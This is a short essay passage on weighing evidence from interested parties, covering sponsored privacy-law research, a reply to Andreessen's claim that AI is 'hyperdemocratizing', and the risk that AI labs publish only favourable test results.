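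Data from research with an interested sponsor can still be useful if other people can test the conclusions. Two of the economists who studied Europe's privacy law had support from an interested group, but a later comparison of industries tested their result without relying on anyone's impartiality.

An argument can also be judged without considering the speaker's financial interest. Andreessen said that AI was proving "hyperdemocratizing" because about 600 million people already used it. Nonzero answered that a few companies can control a technology that everybody uses, and that they gain more influence as people come to depend on it. The strength of that reply doesn't depend on whether Andreessen owns AI shares.

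Test results from inside a lab are harder to use, because the lab can withhold the worst ones even if every figure it publishes is accurate. A listener needs to know which tests the lab ran as well as how the model did on them. The lab could publish a list of tests before running them, or let an outsider choose and run other tests.
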